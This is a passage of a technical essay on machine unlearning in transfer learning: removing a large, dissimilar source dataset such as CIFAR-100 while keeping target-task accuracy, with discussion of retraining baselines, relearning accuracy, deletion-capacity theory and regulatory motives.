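# Unlearning a Source Task While Keeping the Target Task: Forgetting a Large, Dissimilar Dataset

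## Machine unlearning and transfer learning in brief

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model that has already been trained. According to Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang introduced the concept in 2015, and it drew wide attention once privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation required companies to delete a user's data on request. Unlike a database, a trained model has no separate record to delete, because each training example has slightly changed most of the numbers that make up the model.

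Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task, the source task, as the starting point for another, the target task. Machine unlearning applies when the model's owner wants to remove the source task and keep the target task.

### Training a network

A neural network classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It passes an image through a stack of layers and outputs one raw score, or logit, per class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities: $q_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

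Training needs a loss, which measures how wrong these probabilities are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $\ell = -\sum_k y_k \log q_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Only the correct class contributes to the sum, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

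The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight. Training starts from random weights. Each step draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient, and moves every weight a little against its slope: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Every step starts from the result of all earlier steps, and the order of the batches is random. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give both facts as reasons why nobody can simply subtract one example's contribution afterwards.

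The network can be divided into two parts. The feature extractor, usually every layer except the last, turns an image into a vector of numbers called features. The classification head turns those features into class probabilities. Because the head's only input is the features, an engineer can replace it with a head for different classes without changing the feature extractor. An engineer can also lower accuracy by damaging only the head, which leaves the features intact, so low accuracy is weak evidence that the network has forgotten anything.

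A network can be trained on probabilities instead of hard labels. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. These probabilities contain more information than the label alone. For example, a picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is far larger than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. Hinton and colleagues divide all logits by a number above 1, called the temperature, before the softmax so that these small probabilities have more influence on training.

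The usual measure of the mismatch between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_k P(k) \log \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$, where $P$ is the teacher's probabilities and $Q$ is the student's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it equals the cross-entropy between them minus a term that depends only on the teacher. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. For example, the divergence is 0.37 when $P$ is (0.9, 0.1) and $Q$ is (0.5, 0.5), but 0.51 when they are swapped.

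Distillation can teach a student to identify a class that is missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits and left every 3 out of the data on which the student learned to match the teacher. The student still classified 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set correctly after the experimenters raised one parameter, the head's bias towards the class "3". It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to that class when shown other digits, such as 2s and 8s. A teacher used to preserve one ability may therefore also pass on an ability that is meant to be removed.

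### Reusing a source model

In transfer learning, an engineer trains a network on a large source dataset, replaces the head, and continues training on the target dataset. The remaining layers can stay frozen, so that only the new layers learn, or they can be trained too, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a large network on very little target data risks overfitting, where the network fits the few training examples but does badly on new ones.

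In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how well features transfer at each layer. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into two groups of 500, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer network on one group, then copied its first layers into a new network for the other group. With the copied layers frozen, the first two transferred almost perfectly. The fourth to seventh transferred clearly worse, partly because later features are specific to the old classes and partly because copying only some of the layers separated neighboring layers that had adapted to each other.

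When the copied layers kept learning, the new network beat one trained from scratch on the same images by 1.6 percent on average. A control network, with layers copied from the same group and the same total training time, showed no gain. So the benefit came from the other group's images, and it remained after 450,000 further training steps. This helps transfer learning, but it also means that ordinary fine-tuning on a new task, even for a long time, does not remove the first dataset's influence.

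Transfer learning helps much more when target data are scarce. In *Disposable Transfer Learning for Selective Source Task Unlearning*, Koh, Shon and colleagues (2023) used two standard collections of small images. The source was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the target was one percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 500 pictures in ten classes. A network trained only on those 500 pictures reached 35.12 percent accuracy on the target task, while one pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned on the same pictures reached 70.93 percent.

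### The retrained model as the goal

Unlearning divides the training set $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, the data whose influence must be removed, and a retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. The obvious way to remove that influence is to train a new model from random weights on $D_r$ only. Most of the field treats this retrained model as what perfect unlearning would produce.

Under Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of unlearning, training a model with extra data and then unlearning them must produce the same probability distribution of models as training without those data in the first place. The definition uses distributions because training is random. Two runs on identical data end at different weights, so it would make no sense to require the weights of one particular retrained model. Two models trained on different data can also, in principle, end at the same weights. Inspecting the weights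 therefore can't show whether the data were unlearned, and the guarantee has to come from the procedure that produced the weights.

Exact unlearning meets this definition in full. Retraining does so trivially, and the work lies in making it cheaper. The method of Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), prepares for deletion before training starts:

1. Split the training set at random into $S$ separate shards.
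2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange between them.
3. Within a shard, add the data in slices, and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To classify a new input, let the models vote.

If someone then asks to delete an example, the owner restores the one model whose shard contained it to the last checkpoint saved before training on that example, and retrains from there. The other models don't need retraining because they were never trained on it.

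With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method handled 8 deletions from shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images with the right class among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Each model had only a twentieth of the data, which is too little for a task with 1,000 classes.

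The savings also disappear quickly as the number of deletions grows. When $K$ random examples are deleted from $N$ examples split into $S$ shards, the expected number of examples to retrain on is $N(1-(1-1/S)^K) - K$. With 20 shards, one deletion requires 5 percent of a full retraining, 20 deletions require about 64 percent, and 60 require about 95 percent. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit for useful savings at three deletions per shard. In their experiments, sharding stopped helping when deletions reached 0.075 percent of the dataset, and slicing stopped helping at 0.003 percent. They considered this acceptable because real deletion requests concern about one example in a million.

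Training a separate model on each shard loses whatever the models could have learned from the shards together, as Dukler, Bowman and colleagues point out in *SAFE*. They let some shards share data, and retrain the models for all the linked shards after a deletion. If each source of data has its own shards, the owner can drop a whole source by dropping its models. But then the source has contributed nothing to the features learned from the others, so no transfer learning has taken place.

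Bourtoule and colleagues combined SISA with transfer learning. They started every shard's model from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and sharded only the CIFAR-100 data. With ten shards, the accuracy gap shrank to about four points. This setup can delete the CIFAR-100 images, but the ImageNet training stays in every model permanently.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and requires only that the unlearned model be statistically close to the retrained one. Some methods come with a deletion guarantee, which is a proven bound on this distance, but most are evaluated by measurement. *CoUn* (Khalil, Setayesh and Li, 2025) uses a typical set of four scores: accuracy on the retain set, on the forget set and on test images, and the success rate of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. It takes the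 difference from the retrained model on each score and averages the four differences. A smaller average is better, because the goal is to match the retrained model's scores rather than to maximize them.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. When Khalil and colleagues removed a tenth of CIFAR-10, retraining took 27.37 quadrillion arithmetic operations and the approximate methods took between 6 and 9 quadrillion. However, measuring how close an approximate method comes to retraining requires the retrained model that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Retraining for this comparison is practical with small images.

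### Some random images, or one class in ten

Much of the field's evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 images in ten classes. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) name the two standard exercises, random data forgetting and class-wise forgetting. The forget set is a random sample of the training images in the first and all the images of one class in the second. The retrained model behaves quite differently in each.

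Khalil and colleagues retrained a network without a random tenth of the training images (the forget set), then tested it on the trucks in that set. It labeled 97.42 percent of them correctly. The retain set still contained many trucks that looked much like the missing ones. In this case, successful forgetting leaves accuracy on the forget set nearly unchanged, and a method that makes the model fail on those images goes too far.

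Then they retrained without any trucks. The network couldn't label trucks correctly because it had no truck class, but it labeled 69.32 percent of them as automobiles, 13.47 percent as airplanes and 12.60 percent as ships. Its features still placed trucks near other vehicles. Even perfect unlearning leaves this sort of knowledge in place, because the network also learns it from the retain set.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) removes single classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It keeps the retrained model as its standard and adds an untrained network as a second reference. If a class can be recovered even from the untrained network's random features, the cause is probably plain texture or color, so recovering it from an unlearned model is not enough to show that traces of the class have survived.

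Membership inference is also harder to interpret when a whole class is forgotten. If the forgotten images are chosen at random, they come from the same pool as the test images, so an attacker who can tell the two sets apart has found a real trace of training. In class-wise forgetting, the test images don't include the forgotten class, so an attacker can use that difference to separate them. *Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that all the methods it compared did badly on this measure for that reason.

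### What the classic setting takes for granted

Both exercises assume a small forget set, commonly a tenth of the data. Fan and colleagues tested five methods and found that what worked at 10 percent did not necessarily work at 50. In Khalil and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the average gap between the retrained model and one fine-tuned on the retain set grew from 3.36 points to 6.89 as the forget set increased from 10 to 50 percent of the data. When the forget set is a source dataset, it can be 99 percent of everything the model trained on.

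They also assume that the forget set is the same kind of data as the retain set. A random sample satisfies this by construction. A whole class fits less well, though the trucks come from the same collection as the other nine classes and share their image size and head. Allouah and colleagues note that most methods with formal guarantees need this assumption, and treat forget data from a different distribution as a separate problem. Koh and colleagues described the earlier literature as forgetting "only a small portion of a single kind of training data". A source task does not fit that description, because it makes up a large part of the training data and has its own images and labels.

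The retrained model is a sensible standard as long as it performs well. After a random tenth of CIFAR-10 was removed, it still classified 94.67 percent of test images correctly, so an owner loses little accuracy by aiming to match it. But when the forget set is the source dataset, the retrained model is the target-only model, which reached 35.12 percent accuracy, compared with 70.93 percent for the transfer-learned model.

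The remaining assumption is that retraining takes too much compute, and that a useful method must take far less. This is why approximate unlearning exists, and the assumption is reasonable for large models. With a target dataset of only 500 images, however, retraining takes little compute, and the owner of a transfer-learned model could do it at any time. The obstacle is the retrained model's low accuracy.

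## Why forgetting a source task is a different problem

In August 2023, Koh and colleagues described a company that wants to release a model without giving away the private data behind it. Some of the largest pre-training datasets, such as Google's JFT-300M image collection, exist only inside one company. Suppose the company pre-trains a network on such a dataset, fine-tunes it for one product and publishes the result. Anyone who downloads the network can fine-tune it again for another task, and so benefit from the private data without seeing them.

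Fine-tuning for the product does little to prevent this. After Koh and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-100 network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 71.54 to 67.46 percent. They then trained the network on about 730 photographs of house numbers, a task it had never seen, and it reached 61.97 percent accuracy, compared with 60.82 percent for the original pre-trained network trained on the same photographs. Releasing the transfer-learned model therefore gives away about as much as releasing the pre-trained one.

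### The problem as Koh and colleagues set it

Their proposal, disposable transfer learning, adds a stage to ordinary transfer learning. With $D_s$ for the source dataset and $D_t$ for the target dataset, the owner goes through three steps:

1. Pre-train a network on $D_s$ from random weights.
2. Fine-tune it on $D_t$. This gives the transfer-learned model, $\theta_{tl}$.
3. Continue training $\theta_{tl}$ with a loss that has one term for forgetting the source task and another for keeping the target task. Koh and colleagues call this step knowledge disposal. Its result is the unlearned model, $\theta_u$.

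The source dataset is assumed to be much larger than the target dataset. In the main experiment it is 100 times larger, with 50,000 images from CIFAR-100 against 500 from CIFAR-10. If the target dataset were large, the owner could train on it alone and would have nothing to unlearn.

Each task also has its own classification head, a single linear layer on top of the shared feature extractor. The owner can easily delete the source head, but someone else can attach and train a new one almost as easily. The owner therefore needs to remove the source-task information from the feature extractor, which the target task also uses.

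Finally, the owner still has the source data and can use it during disposal. This is realistic for a company that collected the data itself, but not for someone who downloaded a pre-trained network.

"Transfer unlearning" sounds similar but is the reverse problem. In *Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning* (2024), the source data stay fixed and the deletion requests are for part of the target data.

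### Retraining costs little and loses the gain

Retraining without the source task takes little compute, so the usual reason for avoiding retraining does not apply. In the supplement to Koh and colleagues' *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning*, fine-tuning takes 30 passes over the target data, while pre-training and disposal each take 90 passes over the source data. Training a target-only model on the fine-tuning schedule would process 15,000 images, while disposal processes 4.5 million, or 300 times as many.

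So the owner uses far more computation to avoid retraining than retraining would take, because the target-only model scores only 35.12 percent, compared with 70.93 percent for the transfer-learned model. The other two experiments have similar gaps. With CIFAR-100 as the source and 500 images from STL-10, another collection of object photographs, as the target, the target-only model scores 39.58 percent and the transfer-learned model 63.45 percent. With TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as the source and a tenth of CIFAR-100 as the target, the scores are 25.16 and 55.99 percent.

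*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) mentions this loss in a footnote on the expense of retraining: retraining discards the benefits of everything the old model learned. Retraining a large language model without a few documents restores nearly all of those benefits, but retraining on 500 images can't.

A language-model experiment shows the same thing more clearly. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) wanted models that could answer medical or mathematical questions and do nothing else. As an alternative to unlearning, they also trained a network from random weights on only the data for the ability they wanted to keep. It never learned basic language, and its scores were close to zero.

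### Why both wishes cannot hold in full

The accuracy the owner wants to keep depends on the source data. The target-only model and the transfer-learned model were trained on the same 500 target images, so the 35.81-point difference in their accuracy comes from CIFAR-100. Removing all influence of CIFAR-100 would remove those points too.

The formal definitions of unlearning lead to the same conclusion. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same probability distribution as the retrained one, so any measurement of the two models, including accuracy on the target task, must also have the same distribution.

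Approximate unlearning leaves some room, but not enough. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard version with two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $R$ of possible models, it requires

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\theta_{tgt} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models swapped, where $\theta_{tgt}$ is the retrained model, here the target-only model. Let $R$ be all networks that score at least 60 percent on the target task. Suppose that one target-only training run in a million gets that far, and that $\delta$ is negligible. For the unlearned model to score 60 percent in 95 runs out of 100, $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 950,000, so $\varepsilon$ must be about 13.8. A guarantee that lets an outcome become almost a million times more likely guarantees very little.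 The better the owner keeps the gain, the weaker the strongest deletion guarantee that could still be true.

This leaves open whether the useful part of the source training can be separated from the rest. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task in which one skill depends on others. In each of four easy subtasks, a network must tell whether four particular bits in a string contain an odd number of ones. In the hard task, it must tell this for all 16 bits together. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone had learned it after two billion examples, but 27 of 40 learned it when the training also included the easy subtasks.

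Michaud and colleagues propose that the network computes the four small answers in an early layer and combines them in a later one. If so, deleting the four easy skills from that network would also delete the hard one, which is made up of them. They also trained networks on two unrelated groups of subtasks and removed neurons that one group didn't need. A little more training often recovered some of the other group's skill. How entangled the two groups were varied greatly with the random starting weights.

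They call the task fairly contrived, and many narrow skills can be learned without broad training. Classifying CIFAR-10 images is one such skill if the model trains on all 50,000 training images instead of 500. An image classifier probably lies between the extremes. Features for edges and fur are useful for both datasets, while features that distinguish one kind of flower from another are useful mainly for CIFAR-100. The model's owner can hope to remove the flower features but has to keep the edge features.

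### A goal in two parts

No single reference model has everything the owner wants, so Koh and colleagues in effect use two. The transfer-learned model is the benchmark for target accuracy, and the target-only model shows how little information about the source a network can contain.

The comparison with the target-only model needs a measure that deleting the source head can't fool. Koh and colleagues therefore train the model again and see how well it does. Let $\theta_0$ be the model under test and $D_p$ a test task, which may be part of the source dataset or something new. Fine-tune $\theta_0$ on the training part of $D_p$ with a fixed training recipe $A$:

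$$\theta' = \mathrm{Train}_A(\theta_0, D_p^{\text{train}}).$$

The relearning accuracy of $\theta_0$ is then the accuracy of $\theta'$ on the test part:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{re}(\theta_0; D_p) = \mathrm{Acc}(\theta'; D_p^{\text{test}}).$$

Koh and colleagues call this piggyback learning accuracy. It depends on the model, the recipe and the number of training images, so two relearning accuracies are comparable only if the recipe and number of images are the same. The supplement gives the following figures, in percent, for the experiment with 500 CIFAR-10 images as the target.

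| Starting point | Tenth of CIFAR-100 | Tenth of STL-10 | 1% of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.75 | 39.58 | 22.40 |
| Target-only model | 27.67 | 41.90 | 31.33 |
| Transfer-learned model | 68.10 | 65.25 | 61.97 |

The goal can now be written as two conditions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_t(\theta_u) \approx \mathrm{Acc}_t(\theta_{tl}), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{re}(\theta_u; D_p) \approx \mathrm{Acc}_{re}(\theta_{tgt}; D_p).$$

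In this experiment, the unlearned model should score about 71 percent on CIFAR-10. After retraining on a tenth of CIFAR-100, it should score only about 28 percent on CIFAR-100. Either condition is easy to meet alone, because the transfer-learned model already meets the first and the target-only model meets the second.

Whether any model can meet both depends on the test task. Nine of the ten STL-10 classes are also CIFAR-10 classes. A network that recognizes 71 percent of CIFAR-10 images must have features that help with STL-10, whatever it has forgotten about CIFAR-100, so its relearning accuracy on STL-10 probably can't be as low as 41.90 percent. House numbers have less in common with CIFAR-10. A fairer reference would be a network trained to 71 percent accuracy on more CIFAR-10 images and no CIFAR-100 images. Its relearning accuracy would show how much being able to classify CIFAR-10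 images helps on its own.

Other work on relearning also compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tunes unlearned language models on harmless data that exclude the forgotten content. The unlearned models tend to recover that content, whereas a model retrained without it ideally would not after the same fine-tuning.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) measures the difference between unlearning a skill and never having learned it in chess models. The experimenters used gradient ascent (training to raise the loss) to remove the skill of keeping the king safe. They then resumed training without the answers for positions in which the king is in check. Within 12 steps, the models' king safety score was back at 0.81 to 0.91, while the score of models that had never learned the skill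 changed by less than 0.03. Testing only right after unlearning would have missed this recovery.

The two settings compare as follows, with Koh and colleagues' main experiment as the example of source-task forgetting.

| | Classic unlearning | Forgetting a source task |
|---|---|---|
| Size of forget set to retain set | Commonly 1 to 9 | 100 to 1 |
| Kind of data | One dataset | Two different datasets |
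| Labels | One set of classes, one head | Separate classes and heads |
| Reference model | Retrained model | Transfer-learned model for target accuracy, target-only model for relearning |
| Cost | Retraining is expensive, and the method must be cheaper | Retraining is cheap, and disposal costs about 300 times as much |
| Test of success | Same scores as the retrained model | High target accuracy and low relearning accuracy |

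### Why the owner wants to forget

How good a standard the two-part goal is depends on the owner's motive.

**Protecting a private dataset.** This is Koh and colleagues' motive, and the two-part goal fits it well. The company has the right to use its data and doesn't mind if traces of them remain, as long as a competitor can't benefit from them. The competitor could always start from random weights, so the company gives away only the advantage over that starting point, which is 42.35 points on CIFAR-100 if it releases the transfer-learned model. Relearning accuracy should be low on any task that a competitor might care about, including tasks unrelated to the source. It should preferably be even lower than the target-only model's, since a network that learns more slowly protects the data better.

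Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often interpret the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation as covering trained models, though whether and how it does is still under discussion. A deletion request from one person concerns only that person's images. The rest of the source dataset stays, so this is the classic unlearning problem.

A company may have to erase a whole source dataset if it should never have used it. The EDPB (2024), the board of European data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models at the Irish authority's request. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) lists the remedies that authorities may impose when a company has developed a model with unlawfully processed data. They range from a fine to erasing the whole dataset, the model, or both, depending on the facts and on what is proportionate, including whether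 retraining is possible.

For such an order, the retrained model is the safe standard. Retraining on 500 images takes so little effort that a company could hardly call it disproportionate. To avoid it, the company would have to argue for keeping the better accuracy, which a regulator may see as what the order should remove.

**Removing an unwanted ability.** Michaud and colleagues argue that narrow models may be safer than general ones because they may have fewer dangerous abilities, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. An owner with this motive wants to remove a particular ability, so relearning accuracy should be close to that of a model that never had it, but only on tasks that test that ability. Ideally, the model would still learn harmless tasks quickly.

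Relearning is still the right test here. Sasaki and colleagues reduced the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers to a few percent at most, while keeping the medical or mathematical ability. Then they fine-tuned one of their models on 400 ordinary instructions, and the rate rose to about 40 percent. They conclude that the harmful abilities were suppressed but not fully erased. They recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards, a condition that an owner can't enforce after publishing the weights.

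### Whether this counts as unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (*Position*, 2026) would say that a model that keeps the gain has not unlearned. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the forget set. If the forget set gave the original model an ability that the retrained model lacks, the unlearned model must lack it too. A method designed to preserve that ability may be useful, but in their view it solves a different problem.

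Their example has the same structure as transfer learning. A company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, which makes the model better at mathematics in general, and later has to unlearn the data. If the model refuses to reproduce the original solutions but keeps the improved ability, the company still has what it took. By the same argument, the 35.81 points on CIFAR-10 were taken from CIFAR-100.

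Regulators have acted on similar reasoning. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had kept photos it had promised to delete. The settlement order required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, and also the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The World Privacy Forum added that a company allowed to go on using such a model keeps the gains from its improper behavior. Higher accuracy on a target task is a gain of this kind, even if nobody can recover any photo from the network.

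An owner who unlearns a source task wants to remove an ability rather than a record. A company that does this to protect its own dataset wronged nobody by training on it, so it has no obligation to give up the accuracy it gained. An owner who removes a dangerous ability wants the model to be unable to do something, and the model's accuracy on a harmless target task is irrelevant to that goal.

Triantafillou and colleagues allow for part of this reply. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behavior, including examples of it outside the forget set. But they also define unlearning by comparison with a retrained model, one that never saw any example of the behavior. The two goals are therefore the same when the forget set already contains all such examples. If the behavior is the source task and the forget set is the whole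 source dataset, both goals are to match the target-only model and its 35.12 percent.

However, they exclude general abilities such as detecting edges. Many different training examples can teach these, so there may be no natural subset to leave out, and removing the abilities may need another definition. Such abilities are probably much of what a target task gains from its source. The owner's position is therefore defensible if the owner claims only that the model can no longer do the source task and can't quickly relearn it, but keeps general features it learned from the source data.

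I think the objection is right about the law and about the word "unlearning", at least where the source data were unlawful, while the reply is right where the owner had a right to the data. Yoon and colleagues themselves accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if a qualifier states what is guaranteed. For a source task, the qualifier would name the abilities that should be gone and state how many examples and how much training were used to try to restore them.

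## What theory says about large and dissimilar forget sets

A source task is much larger than a classic forget set, and its data differ in kind from the retained data. Mathematical work on unlearning has mostly studied size and dissimilarity separately. Nearly all of it also aims to match a model retrained without the forget set. When the forget set is a source task, that model is the one trained only on the target task, which has 35.12 percent accuracy.

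### How many examples a model can lose

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, asked how many training examples an owner can unlearn before the model becomes clearly worse on new data. They called this number the deletion capacity. Let $F(w)$ be the average loss of a model $w$ on new examples, and $F^*$ the lowest average loss that any choice of weights achieves. The gap between them is the excess risk. If $w_U$ is the model after unlearning the set $U$, the deletion capacity is the largest $m$ for which

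$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|U| \le m} F(w_U) - F^*\Big] \le 0.01.$$

The unlearning method must also satisfy a guarantee with tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, similar to the one in the previous section. The maximum represents the worst case, where an adversary picks the $m$ examples whose removal does the most damage.

Suppose the training set is 1,000 numbers, half of them zeros and half ones, and the model is a single number used to predict new numbers drawn in the same way. Under squared loss the best model is 0.5, and training returns the average of the training set. Exact unlearning only requires subtracting the deleted numbers from the total and dividing by the new count. An owner who cares only about the loss on the remaining data can delete 999 numbers. But an adversary who deletes only ones pulls the average down. After 166 deletions the average is 0.4005 and the excess risk on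 new numbers is just under 0.01. One more deletion pushes the risk above 0.01. With random deletions, the owner could remove about 975 numbers before the expected excess risk reached 0.01.

Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some learning problems, the deletion capacity of any method is at most $cn$, even if the method can use all the remaining data. Here $n$ is the size of the training set and $c$ is a constant below 1.

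Early guarantees covered far less than a constant fraction of the training data, because the number of deletions they allowed shrank as the model grew. One approach is differential privacy, which trains a model so that no single example can change it much. The owner can then leave the model as it is when deletion requests arrive. For a model with $d$ weights trained on $n$ examples, the number of deletions this allows is proportional to $n/\sqrt{d}$. Huang and Canonne (2023) proved in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* that methods of this type can't do better. Sekhari and colleagues reached $n/d^{1/4}$ with a method that stores some statistics about the training data and uses the deleted examples. Ignoring constants, a model with ten million weights and 50,500 training examples could handle about 16 deletions with differential privacy and 900 with their method.

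Allouah and colleagues removed the dependence on $d$. Their method has three steps:

1. Train on all the data until the weights are very close to the minimum of the loss.
2. After a deletion request, continue training on the retain set until the weights are very close to the minimum of the retain loss.
3. Add a little random noise to every weight.

The guarantee depends on the retain loss having a single minimum. Retraining from scratch would end near the same point as unlearning, so the two models differ only slightly, and the noise hides the difference. To bound the loss on new data as well, Allouah and colleagues assume strong convexity, meaning the loss curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. They also limit how steep and how sharply curved it can be. If the forget set comes from the same distribution as the retain set, the owner can delete on the order of $n\sqrt{\alpha}$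 examples while keeping the excess risk below $\alpha$. Known lower bounds show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The fraction is constant but can be small. The part of their bound that depends on the number of deletions $f$ is

$$\frac{6LR^2}{\mu^2}\left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature and $R$ is the steepest slope. If all three equal 1 and the limit is 0.01, the owner can delete about 4 percent of the data. Deleting 50,000 of 50,500 examples gives 5.88, which is 588 times the limit. This does not prove that forgetting 99 percent must fail, because the bound covers the worst possible choice of examples. But it offers no useful guarantee at that size.

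The assumption of a single minimum is a bigger problem for transfer learning. If the target loss had only one minimum, training on the target data for long enough would lead to the same model from any starting point. Pre-training would save time but could not raise the final accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning would erase the source task completely. But Yosinski and colleagues found that in real networks, the benefit of the first dataset survived 450,000 further training steps. The gain the owner wants to keep exists because neural networks violate this assumption.

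### When the forget data come from another distribution

Allouah and colleagues also analyzed the case where the forget data can be anything, while the retained examples come from the distribution on which the model must perform. This case is closer to forgetting a source task, and the size of the forget set matters less. The error that remains after perfect optimization is proportional to $1/(n-f)$, so it depends on the number of examples retained rather than the number forgotten. Their table gives a capacity of $n-1$ for the method above, though the error is small only if enough examples remain.

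Forgetting 99 percent of the data is therefore possible under this definition. But the resulting model is only as good as one trained on the 500 retained images, which the owner could have trained without any unlearning. This is full success under the theory because its definition measures accuracy after the source data are removed and doesn't include any benefit from having trained on them.

Allouah and colleagues found that the difficulty is computing time. They define computational deletion capacity as the largest number of examples a method can remove within a given time budget. Their method starts from the trained model, so it is fast only if that model is close to the minimum of the retain loss. The distance from the model to that minimum is at most $2Rf/(\mu n)$ when the data are similar and the slope of the loss is bounded, but it has no upper bound when the data are dissimilar, even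 if only one example is forgotten.

Allouah and colleagues proved that one forget example can push the trained model any chosen distance from the retrained one, so in the worst case unlearning takes longer than retraining. For example, suppose a model learns the average of its training numbers. If 999 retained numbers average 0 and the one number to forget is 1,000,000, the trained model is at 1,000 and the retrained model is at 0. Retraining from a starting point near 0 is almost finished when it begins, while unlearning has to move the model back from 1,000.

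Their remedy is to limit the influence of unusual examples during the original training. At each step, the trainer computes a separate gradient for each example. For each weight, it sorts the gradient values, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. With 1,000 examples and $f = 100$, the middle 800 values determine each weight's update. Extreme examples have little effect, so the trained model ends near the minimum of the retain loss, and unlearning time no longer depends on how extreme the forget data are. In a regression experiment with 1,000 examples, some with shifted labels, unlearning took up to ten times as long without this precaution.

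The proof requires the forget set to be at most a third of the data, and less for some losses. With 50,000 source images and 500 target images, dropping the 50,000 largest slopes and the 50,000 smallest would leave nothing to average. Trimming fewer wouldn't help, because the target images are the unusual ones in this mixture. The precaution also defeats the purpose of pre-training, since it works by limiting how much the model learns from the forget data.

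### A formula for small forget sets

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, studied models that perform several tasks with shared layers. They derived a formula for how much removing the forget set changes the loss on a retained example. Let $L_r$ and $L_f$ be the average losses on the retain and forget sets, $\theta^*$ the model trained on both, $\theta_r$ the retrained model, and $\rho = |D_f|/|D_r|$ the ratio of their sizes. At a minimum the slopes cancel, so

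$$\nabla L_r(\theta^*) + \rho\,\nabla L_f(\theta^*) = 0.$$

If the two models are close together, a straight-line approximation of the slopes around $\theta_r$ gives

$$\theta_r - \theta^* = \rho\,H_r^{-1}\nabla L_f(\theta_r) + O(\rho^2).$$

Here $H_r$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. For a retained example with loss $\ell$, the change is then

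$$\ell(\theta_r) - \ell(\theta^*) = \rho\,\nabla \ell(\theta_r)^\top H_r^{-1}\nabla L_f(\theta_r) + O(\rho^2).$$

The main term is large when the gradients of the retained example and the forget set lie along the same directions, especially directions in which the retain loss is flat. It is zero when the two gradients are orthogonal after adjusting for curvature.

The term $O(\rho^2)$ covers everything that shrinks at least as fast as $\rho^2$ as $\rho$ goes to zero. Huang and colleagues drop it because they assume the retain set is much larger than the forget set. If the owner deletes a tenth of the data, $\rho$ is 1/9 and $\rho^2$ is about 0.012. With 50,000 source images to forget and 500 target images to keep, $\rho$ is 100 and $\rho^2$ is 10,000.

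A model with one weight, $\theta$, illustrates the error. Let the retain loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, with its minimum at 0, and the forget loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, with its minimum at 1. Training on both gives exactly $\theta^* = \rho/(1+\rho)$, while the formula without its last term gives $\theta^* \approx \rho$.

| Ratio of forgotten to retained data | True trained weight | Weight from the formula |
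|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
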